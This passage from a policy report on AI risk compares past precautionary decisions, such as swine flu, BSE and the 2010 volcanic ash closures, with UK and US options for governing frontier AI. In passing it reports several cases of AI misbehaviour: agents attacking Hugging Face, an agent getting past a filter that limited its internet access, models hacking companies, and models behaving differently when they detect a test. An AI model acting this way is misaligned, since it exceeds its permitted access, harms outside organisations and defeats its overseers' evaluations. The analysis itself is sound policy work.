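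Sencer also combined the decision to order the vaccine with the decision to inject it. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and needed an order within about two weeks, but the government could have decided later whether to inject it. Russell Alexander, a committee member, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it, and got no answer.

Sencer's staff had a serious argument against stockpiling. The vaccine took two weeks to produce immunity, while flu developed within days of infection and could cross the country by plane. Kilbourne, who had pressed for immediate vaccination, still defended it three decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006). Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the vaccine at once but waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak, before using it. Leading sceptics told them that vaccination could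 have been planned and finished within two months of a trigger. That might have been too slow if the virus had spread as fast as Sencer feared.

President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided $135 million. Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government responsible for injury claims. By then, nobody had reported a case of swine flu anywhere in the world for six months. Ford had asked his officials in July whether anything had changed, and they said a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were dropping every week, but Neustadt and Fineberg pointed out that an "unknown" probability can't fall. Ministers could have the same trouble with "highly uncertain" in the AISI letter, since those words might be equally true after a year of good or bad news.

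Vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an illness that often causes paralysis. Early figures suggested that vaccinated people were 11 times as likely as unvaccinated people to develop it, though their risk was only about 1 in 105,000, and their risk of dying from it was about 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would mean about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

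The original decision was better than its reputation suggests. Even with a 2% chance of a pandemic, a programme that caused 20 deaths would save more lives than it took, on average, if it could prevent over 1,000 deaths in a pandemic. But if the chance had fallen to 1 in 10,000 by October, the programme would have needed to prevent over 200,000 deaths in a pandemic to justify the same risk. Officials couldn't have made this calculation in March, because nobody knew about the side effect, but they could still have planned to reconsider before the injections began.

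Neustadt and Fineberg blamed, among other things, overconfident specialists, a commitment made too early and a failure to prepare to reconsider it. They also credited the programme with a better surveillance system than any before it, which allowed officials to detect the side effect. They thought the lasting effect on public opinion was probably small. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, a later modelling study, instead describes a sustained effect on people's willingness to be vaccinated.

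### Reassurance about beef

Vets identified BSE in British cattle in 1986. Three years later, a working party advising the government gave a clear official warning of a tail risk. It concluded that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong.

To control BSE, ministers banned feeding cattle the remains of cattle and other ruminants, and they took the offal most likely to carry the infection out of human food. But they campaigned to persuade people there was nothing to fear. In March 1996 they announced that BSE had probably caused a new and fatal human brain disease, variant CJD. Nearly 180 people in Britain have died of it. The government had millions of cattle slaughtered, other countries stopped buying British beef, and the crisis cost billions of pounds.

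The judge Lord Phillips led an inquiry into how this had happened. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) says that the government did not conceal the growing knowledge about BSE, but failed to tell people that the perceived likelihood of transmission to humans had changed and kept reassuring them about beef. According to a summary by the Health Foundation, the inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake that left the public feeling betrayed.

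The precautions against BSE worked less well than they should have. Driver (2000) reported in *BSE* that feed companies deliberately broke the ban on bovine offal and that the government enforced it laxly. Lord Phillips thought the biggest factor in the spread was the failure to realise that a tiny amount of infected material could transmit the disease. The long incubation period also hid how many animals were already infected.

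The reassurance and the weak enforcement may have had the same cause. The inquiry's report, quoted in The Independent, describes people who "in their heart of hearts" felt that BSE would never threaten human life. Officials who privately think a precaution is unnecessary are unlikely to check carefully that feed mills are following it. The isolation of OpenAI's test agents before the Hugging Face attack is a recent example of a safeguard that failed in practice.

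The inquiry said that uncertainty can justify action, and that advisers should not understate a risk for fear of alarming the public. Within a year, one of its three members, Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, complained that the officials handling an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease had overlooked its recommendations, Just Food reported. He feared that the inquiry's 16-volume report would go unused, after the inquiry had cost £26 million.

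### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

For more than a decade before Covid-19, the British government had ranked pandemic flu among the most serious risks facing the country. It made plans, built stockpiles and ran exercises, and many people at home and abroad thought Britain was among the best-prepared countries.

However, the plans were for flu, not a coronavirus. The Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, according to a summary by the barristers' chambers Serjeants' Inn (2024). The inquiry also found that the structures for emergency planning were too complex. Starmer (2024), then prime minister, told Parliament that the inquiry's report had found failures of process, planning and policy by all four of the UK's governments.

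The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, which covers the decisions of 2020 to 2022, describes the response as "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). In early 2020 ministers did not appreciate how serious the threat was, partly because of what the inquiry called "misleading assurances" from the health department and a general belief that the country was ready. By the time they considered a compulsory lockdown, it was already unavoidable, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

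A short delay can do this much damage when an infection spreads exponentially. If cases double every three and a half days, a government that waits a week faces four times as many. Measures that might have controlled the smaller outbreak, such as testing and isolating the sick, may no longer be enough for the larger one. Ministers waited because they wanted to avoid a lockdown, and so lost the chance to use milder measures. The inquiry accepted that the lockdowns saved lives but said they became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do.

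More than 200,000 people in the UK died with Covid-19, and the government spent over £300 billion on its response. A better response would have avoided only part of these deaths and spending, since the virus caused heavy losses in most countries. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's announcement, its chair, Heather Hallett, acknowledged that ministers worked under extreme pressure and that there was often "no right answer or good outcome".

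The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and setting up a single independent body by law to be responsible for preparedness. Such a body might have told ministers that their plans covered only one kind of virus, since it would have had more reason to look for that gap than officials whose own department wrote the plans.

### Six days of empty skies

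In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost power in all four engines after flying through volcanic ash over Indonesia, and its crew restarted them only after a long descent. International guidance was to "avoid, avoid, avoid" ash at any concentration, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *A history of ash and aviation*. Airlines could usually do this with little disruption by flying around the cloud.

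When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted on 14 April 2010, the wind carried its ash over some of the busiest airspace in the world. Haines (2010) explained in *Latest statement from CAA Chief Executive* that the guidance on volcanic ash had assumed there would be clear routes around it, but this time there were none. More than 20 countries closed their airspace. Airlines cancelled around 100,000 flights, which stranded up to 10 million passengers, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. FlightGlobal put the airlines' losses at $1.7 billion over six days.

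The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates British aviation, spent those days trying to work out with engine makers, airlines and forecasters whether aircraft could safely fly through thin ash. On 20 April it replaced zero tolerance with a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, and flights resumed. In May it allowed some flights at up to 4 milligrams. Under its later framework, forecasters divide the sky into zones of low, medium and high concentration. Airlines can fly in the low and medium zones if they have agreed a safety case, which is a documented argument that the flights are safe.

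No airliner crashed because of the ash before or after the change. This doesn't prove that the closure was an overreaction, as many airlines believed, because far fewer aircraft were flying during it. It doesn't quite prove that the new limit was right either. The CAA had to rely on what manufacturers thought their engines could tolerate and on a computer model of where the ash would go, while airlines were losing large sums every day. A regulator that had suspended a popular AI model could expect the same pressure to set a limit quickly.

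The authorities' mistake was not setting a safe ash threshold before the eruption. *Report of Proceedings* (Kelleher, 2010), the CAA's own account, attributes the closures directly to the zero-tolerance rule. Once the ash arrived, the regulators had no other way to be sure flying was safe. They worked out a threshold in less than a week, so they could probably have done it in a quiet year, with more time to test engines and without ten million people waiting.

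### Rules that scientists asked for

The warning about genetic engineering came from the scientists doing it. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University joined bacterial DNA to DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer. According to the case study *The Asilomar Conference*, the natural next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop the riskiest work, although nobody had any evidence of harm. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide how that work could resume.

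Their principles became the basis for guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in June 1976. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes how the rules set a level of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Biological containment meant using weakened organisms that could barely survive outside the laboratory. Fairly safe experiments therefore faced few restrictions, while more worrying ones required greater precautions. On the day the NIH published the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

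The feared dangers of recombinant DNA research did not appear, and the NIH relaxed its rules as laboratories gained experience. But the original guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, so people who wanted to loosen them could look as if they were breaking a promise. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, who was NIH director during the first major revision in December 1978, describes the end of a "long struggle" over it. The rules probably delayed the research by two or three years at most.

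The benefit of that delay is harder to establish. Talbot still called the risks hypothetical in 1983. If the danger was never real, the containment prevented no harm, but it did let scientists find this out without risking public health. They could study weakened bacteria under strict containment and use the results to decide what to allow next, so the delay had some option value. The NIH also funded much of the research and could enforce its rules by withdrawing grants, a power no government has over a company like OpenAI.

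### How common are false alarms?

Two of these five cases, swine flu and perhaps genetic engineering, involved precautions against something that never happened. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 examples in which critics had accused governments of regulating a risk that turned out to be negligible or imaginary. They found only four clear false alarms: the swine flu programme and measures against saccharin, irradiated food and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. They concluded that in most of the others the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or no government had actually regulated.

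They concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. A hostile review on Cambridge Network objected to their definition, which counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken preventive action and the authors themselves judged with "high confidence" that the risk was low. Under this definition, a ban on a chemical can't count as a false alarm while scientists are still arguing about the chemical, however expensive the ban was.

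The objection is fair, though the definition is reasonable for its purpose of testing accusations. The review shows that people who complain about overregulation often pick poor examples. But Hansen and Tickner started from complaints rather than from a list of all warnings, so four out of 88 isn't the rate at which official warnings are wrong. They also did not compare the cost of the four mistakes with the benefit of the precautions that proved justified.

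The rest of the European Environment Agency's work has a different selection problem, because its case studies are mostly disasters, such as asbestos, in which governments ignored early evidence of harm. For the first volume, in 2001, the agency looked for examples of unnecessary precautions but found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. It suggested later examining the millennium bug, a date error that people feared would crash computers in 2000. It is hard to judge whether the precautions in that case were unnecessary, since programmers spent years fixing the error and people still disagree about how much would have failed otherwise.

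The five cases here are a biased sample, because people wrote about them when something had gone badly wrong or unusually well. Ministers rarely set up an inquiry into a disaster that didn't happen, so the warnings that governments ignored without consequence are mostly forgotten. The cases are useful for studying how decisions go wrong, but they are little help in judging whether the next warning is true. A fairer test would follow every warning that governments received in some past year, whether or not a disaster followed.

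### Changing course

The CAA could reopen airspace in hours, and the NIH could allow an experiment by changing a rule, but a doctor can't take back an injection. In 1976, Alexander argued for waiting because people should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. Stockpiling the vaccine would have let the government decide later whether to use it, at modest cost. Publishing a model's weights is like giving the injection because it can't be undone, while a supervised trial on the developer's own servers keeps the decision open, as a stockpile would have.

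A government that can reverse a measure also needs to decide in advance what would make it do so. Ford could have stopped the swine flu programme in July, but he had promised vaccine for everybody and had never said what would make him reconsider. After the programme ended, congressional auditors recommended setting dates for formal re-evaluation whenever officials have to act on very limited evidence. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should also write down their assumptions before deciding, and say publicly which evidence would change their plans and what they would do instead. Reviewers need that record to check new facts against.

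AISI's prediction about its Zero Energy network, which turned out to be wrong, was an opportunity to do this with AI. A minister could have decided in advance what the government would do if a model broke in, such as offering urgent help to hospitals and power companies. Officials would then have had a plan to carry out as well as a surprising result to interpret. Triggers for stronger measures are a larger subject, but even this modest trigger would have been better than none.

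Some preparation helps even if the warning is wrong. The surveillance system of 1976 was useful although the epidemic never came. Britain's flu plans, by contrast, were of limited use against any other kind of virus. For AI, both cases support building general resilience rather than spending the whole budget on one imagined catastrophe. Good backups protect a hospital whether its attacker is an AI agent, a teenager or a foreign intelligence service. General preparation still costs money, and ministers are tempted to cut it in quiet years.

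Sometimes these aims conflict. Waiting for a clear trigger keeps a decision reversible, but in early 2020 the evidence that would have convinced everyone came too late to be useful. Whether a government can safely wait depends on how quickly the harm would spread compared with how quickly the government could respond. Sencer and his critics disagreed about this too, and neither side could prove its case.

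### What ministers can't measure in AI

In each of the earlier cases, scientists had something to measure. They could isolate a virus, look for infected tissue in a cow or count the ash particles in a cubic metre of air. Even when they misjudged the infectious dose, as they did with BSE, they agreed that one existed. AI has no equivalent unit of danger. AISI's time horizon measures one ability, on tasks the institute chose, and nobody has established how many hours on that scale would make a model too dangerous to release. Loss of control is even harder to measure because it depends on what a model would do as well as what it can do. Some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use, and may behave differently when tested.

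Warnings about pandemics also have precedents. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) called another pandemic a matter of when rather than "if", and Hallett could base that on a long history of pandemics. The 1976 committee had at least three twentieth-century pandemics to argue about. AISI's directors have no previous AI catastrophe to refer to, so a minister can't cite swine flu as grounds to dismiss their warnings or BSE as proof that they are right.

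AI may also give governments less time to correct their rules. The NIH took two and a half years to agree the first major revision of its guidelines, and the delay did little lasting harm because the science moved slowly enough. If AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months held over the same period, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete would grow about 80-fold.

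## What can a government do without new AI laws?

Without passing an AI law, the British government can test AI models, strengthen the country's defences and press companies to keep their promises, and by the end of November 2026 it was doing all three. Its testers can tell ministers how dangerous a model is, but they can't make the developer act. Better cyber defences are worth paying for even if the worst warnings are wrong, though they can't correct a mistake inside a developer's laboratory. Companies can choose to slow down within days, but they can also reverse that decision.

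### How AISI tests a model

AISI can pay to use a released model like any other customer, or download an open-weight one, but it needs the developer's consent for any further access. In November, according to 10 Downing Street, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He didn't change the need for consent.

Consent matters most for early access to a model that the public can't use yet and for access to a model without its usual safeguards. AISI had the second kind of access when it tested OpenAI's models on its Zero Energy network. A government needs to test a model with its safeguards on to see how well they work today, and with them off to see what a criminal could do after getting round them or stealing the model.

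Help Net Security reported that AISI built Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped review its security design. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research and has separate zones for office work, system management and research. Each model started with no login details on a computer connected to the network. It had to take over the main administrator account in the research zone, and AISI gave it no hints.

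AISI repeated the test about a dozen times per model, because a model can fail once and succeed the next time. It then studied how the models approached the test and found that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools. AISI also published the compromises in the test's design. For example, it had switched off one Windows protection because that feature didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

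Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost only about $2,000 and would take about eight days even if done one after another. If AISI already has a suitable test, a developer can get results before release without much delay, but if AISI has to build one first, the developer may launch the model before the test is ready.

### What happens to the findings

AISI publishes some of its results, and its directors can take their concerns to ministers, as they did in their letter. The NCSC turns results into advice. When AISI announced the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's Peter Haigh told organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days, disconnect old systems they can't patch or monitor, and make sure they can isolate and recover any system an attacker gets into. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift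 in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

A finding about two OpenAI models therefore led to more work for British hospitals and companies, but didn't require OpenAI to do anything. AISI can't order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. It has particular difficulty with models that companies use only in their own laboratories, the ones AISI's directors worry about most. A developer could also respond to an embarrassing result by offering less access next time. This gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests, even if none of them threatens to do so.

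Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that Britain's AISI had over a hundred technical experts. Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States. The equivalent testing agency there, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV.

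Narayan compared the government's task with factory inspection to argue that laws are useless without experts to apply them. Laws to protect children in mills achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate of four people to cover thousands of mills. But those inspectors also had a legal right to enter a mill while it was running, and AISI has no similar right, although it has many more experts.

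### Britain's measures in autumn 2026

In late September, Narayan said that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" and that countries had to build up their defences (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). Two weeks later, the government announced its first measures (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*).

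The most concrete measure was to use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own systems. Two pilots had already helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and ministers decided to extend the programme. The number is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how serious the weaknesses were or how many remain. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The two organisations may count differently, but a government with many departments and a lot of old software probably has far more than 1,000 weaknesses left to find.

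The NCSC and AISI also started planning for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are set up to handle. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so officials may have to contain an attack before anyone knows who can switch the agents off. Someone also needs the authority to disconnect a hospital's systems in the middle of the night, and the hospital has to be able to treat patients without them.

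Burnham announced further measures to MPs on 30 November. He created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The committee costs almost nothing and gives warnings like the AISI letter a regular route to senior ministers. But unlike the preparedness body that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended, it isn't independent of ministers.

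The review will start from a poor position. In January 2026 the government published a £210 million plan for its own cyber security, which created a central Government Cyber Unit to coordinate departments, according to DSIT's *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services*. At the start of the plan, the government admitted that it would miss its target of making all its organisations resilient to known methods of attack by 2030, as the trade body techUK's *Government sets out refreshed plans to strengthen public sector cyber security* explains. Officials have until April 2029 to bring the new arrangements up to full scale, five months after the end of the two-year period covered by the NCSC's warning about an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure, in November 2028. Much of that infrastructure belongs to private companies, but they and the government may face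 the same attackers.

The autumn Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review. The new money will pay for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and better protection for schools, hospitals and local councils. Downing Street didn't say how it would divide the money or how many years it would cover. Separately, Galbraith (2026), in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, reported on two programmes, NERV and Cyber Shield, which aim to expose risks to British infrastructure. The NCSC describes Cyber Shield as a programme to build AI agents that detect, analyse and respond to attacks. Galbraith thought the programmes' success would depend on how well officials carried them out as well as on the technology, and the missed 2030 target supports that view.

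A wider National Cyber Action Plan, which covers businesses and the public as well as the government, was still unpublished at the start of December. Ministers first planned to release it by the end of 2025. They postponed it in July 2026, when Keir Starmer resigned, and then missed a date in mid-November, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026). Downing Street then set a date of 9 December. The delays show that a government can act slowly even when it needs no new law. In November, a House of Lords committee said that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including foreign cyberattacks.

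### Why broad defences are the easiest to justify

People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe can still agree on cyber defence, because ordinary attacks already cost so much. The 2025 breach at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused £1.9 billion of disruption, according to City AM's *Labour pencils £210m cyber plan to curb escalating attacks*. The £500 million in the Budget would be worth spending if it gave the country just over a one in four chance of avoiding another loss of that size. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the chance of human extinction, but it is only a rough guide, since some of the money is for testing models and much of the rest will protect public services rather than carmakers.

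Narayan, for example, told Ahmed that he was much more focused on today's cyber risks, and that it took some significant "logical loops" to get from a misbehaving model to a threat to human existence. Someone who thinks that threat is quite likely would want the same defences, and might want ministers to spend more on them.

Defences also work against open-weight models, which no British law can recall. These models are much cheaper to run than the best closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Better security also gives some protection against loss of control. A model copying itself across the internet would find it harder to get and keep access to new computers, and an agent that escaped from a test would do less damage if the companies it reached had patched their systems.

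But these defences don't stop a developer from training a model it can't control, or alert the developer when its AI systems have started missing one another's mistakes. Cyber security also doesn't protect people from an engineered virus. That requires disease surveillance, vaccines and protective equipment, which would also be useful in a natural pandemic. Narayan said he was worried about biological misuse, but the measures ministers announced that autumn were mostly about computers. To prepare in proportion to all the official warnings, a government would have to do more about biological threats.

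### Government contracts and existing regulators

The government can also set conditions when it buys AI. A department could refuse to buy a model unless AISI has tested it, the developer agrees to report serious faults to the department, and the department can switch to another supplier. The government could enforce these conditions in court as contract terms, without an AI law. Britain already has a voluntary Software Security Code of Practice, which companies such as Cisco and Santander promote. A department could make the code binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts.

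The Procurement Act 2023 limits the conditions that public buyers can set. A condition for taking part in a tender must be a proportionate way of checking that the supplier can perform the contract. A hospital could reasonably ask for evidence that an AI system keeps patients' records safe, but it would struggle to justify demanding that the developer stop training an unrelated model in California. A large developer could also give up British government business rather than meet the conditions, especially if its other customers asked for less.

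Existing regulators have authority over many private organisations that use AI. The Bank of England supervises banks and can require them to keep payments running when a supplier fails. The medicines regulator has rules for software that acts as a medical device, and the Information Commissioner can fine companies that mishandle personal data. Each can ask the organisations it oversees whether they have followed the NCSC's advice, without waiting for an AI bill. For example, the Bank could ask a lender to show that it can isolate an infected system and restore its accounts from a backup.

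These regulators would need technical help, which AISI could provide. If a bank, a hospital and an electricity company all use the same model, it makes little sense for three regulators to investigate it separately. The regulators' main limitation is that they supervise the use of AI in particular industries, so a developer could train a dangerous model without any of them being responsible for it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would help some regulators, for example by requiring reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but it too is mainly about the security of essential services.

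### What companies have promised

Without new laws, governments have few ways to intervene in an AI developer's internal work, so they have relied on developers' own commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Still, it secured commitments that a bill might not have, since Trump had dismissed guardrails earlier that month.

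OpenAI paused some of its work twice that year. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. Within five days OpenAI paused training again, along with most other work in which its most capable models use tools. It also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

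Anthropic's delay was different because no incident had prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to protect its model weights from theft and to make its models behave as intended more reliably. Mathur reported that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it also paused the general release of new advanced models and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained one to research future models.

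Six weeks is a long time in a race where, as Amodei wrote, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is little time to solve a hard scientific problem. At AISI's estimated pace, the length of cyber task that leading models can complete grows by a little over a fifth in that time. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which is much more than any company has offered.

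### Can a government rely on these promises?

The main advantage of voluntary action is speed. OpenAI stopped work within days of its September incident, when a government would still have been trying to find out what had happened. Companies also know their own systems best and can pause one risky kind of training while the rest continues. A voluntary pause is also unlikely to expose the government to the legal challenges that a compulsory suspension would bring.

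Companies have not been equally open, however. After reviewing 141,000 past test runs, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations. KTVU reported that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, but that Google revealed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, and other organisations told US senators that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026), and Google's four-month silence supports their argument.

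A pause is also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts. The blogger accepts that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in an October document for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. That makes the claim more believable, but investors mainly need to know whether a delay will cost them money and have less reason to ask whether the company used the time well.

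Companies can also weaken a promise before they have to act on it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A sensible argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may overtake it and the public may be no safer. But the new policy binds Anthropic least when competition is closest, which is also when every company is under the most pressure to neglect safety.

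Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model, although its rivals were close behind. It acted more cautiously, at least on this occasion, even though its written policy had become weaker. A minister therefore can't predict what a company will do from its pledges alone. Its behaviour also depends on the people running it and on its investors, who can replace them.

Ministers could make these promises easier to check without passing a law. They could ask each developer to publish the conditions for starting and ending a pause, tell AISI before changing them, and let an outside evaluator confirm that the pause took place. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. Such evaluators could check when training began and whether staff kept to the 14-day rule, as long as the company let them report what they found.

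A company could still refuse, and the least careful ones have the most reason to. Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough, and he called for legislation in the same essay that announced Anthropic's delay. Anthropic would benefit if the law put the same burdens on its competitors, but that doesn't make him wrong that promises are weak when only some companies keep them.

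## What do laws on disclosure, incident reporting and audits require?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned many of the AI companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. Large developers must report certain incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and from 2028 Illinois will also make them hire an outside auditor every year. These laws restrict developers much less than a ban or a licence would, and they can give officials evidence that AISI now gets only with a company's consent. But the three state laws let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, and they define reportable incidents so narrowly that the attack on Hugging Face may not count.

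### Four laws compared

California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

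The state laws share most of their wording. The table compares them with the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
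| Computing used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Same, plus a statement of who owns the company | Same as New York | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, keep technical documents |
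| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, under a separate directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

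Legislators use computing power as the threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. According to SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. This may happen soon, given how closely open-weight models now follow the best closed ones on cyber tasks. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold has some duties, including incident reporting, but all three states reserve their main civil penalties for large developers.

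The European law is more demanding in substance. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, and must then assess and reduce the systemic risks as well as describe them. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to send the Commission a safety report on each model and, in most cases, to bring in outside evaluators. The Commission can question whether a developer's precautions are good enough and can restrict a model.

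The penalties differ even more than the duties. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that the law counts as large. A company with worldwide yearly revenue of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million, or 3%. A big developer could treat the Californian penalty as a minor business expense, although a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general might harm it more by driving away customers and damaging its reputation.

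### How publishing a plan can change what a company does

A safety framework under the state laws is a document in which a developer explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using models in its own laboratories. Several companies published such documents before any law required them. The laws also require a company to follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

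Suppose a developer's framework promises outside tests before the company releases any model that might help novices make a virus. A few days before a launch, the tests are unfinished and a competitor has just released a rival product. The laws give the company's lawyers a reason to delay the launch. Otherwise, the safety team could argue only that breaking the promise would be wrong or embarrassing. The laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

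Publication also lets investors, customers and journalists compare companies' thresholds and ask why they differ. AISI can check developers' claims about their safeguards against its own test results.

Developers write their own promises, which weakens these laws. None of the three states requires a framework to achieve a minimum level of safety, so a company that promises less has fewer ways to break the law. A cautious lawyer might advise replacing "we will not release" with "we will consider whether to release". A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could remove a pledge to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, without violating the law.

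The state laws cover models that companies use only internally. Developers have to publish a report on a new model only when they make it available to others, but large developers also have to send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California a developer can set another reasonable schedule itself, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it, according to New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

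These summaries could be the most useful part of the laws for anyone worried about AI systems checking one another's work. An official who reads four of them a year might notice that people are reviewing a shrinking share of a developer's code. But the developer decides what to assess and what to put in the summary, and the official has no explicit right to inspect the laboratory.

British officials might not see the summaries. California keeps them confidential, and its list of bodies that may receive incident reports includes the federal government but no foreign governments. New York lets its regulator share both summaries and incident reports with "other governmental entities", which might include AISI. To get this information reliably, British ministers would need an agreement with the states or a British law.

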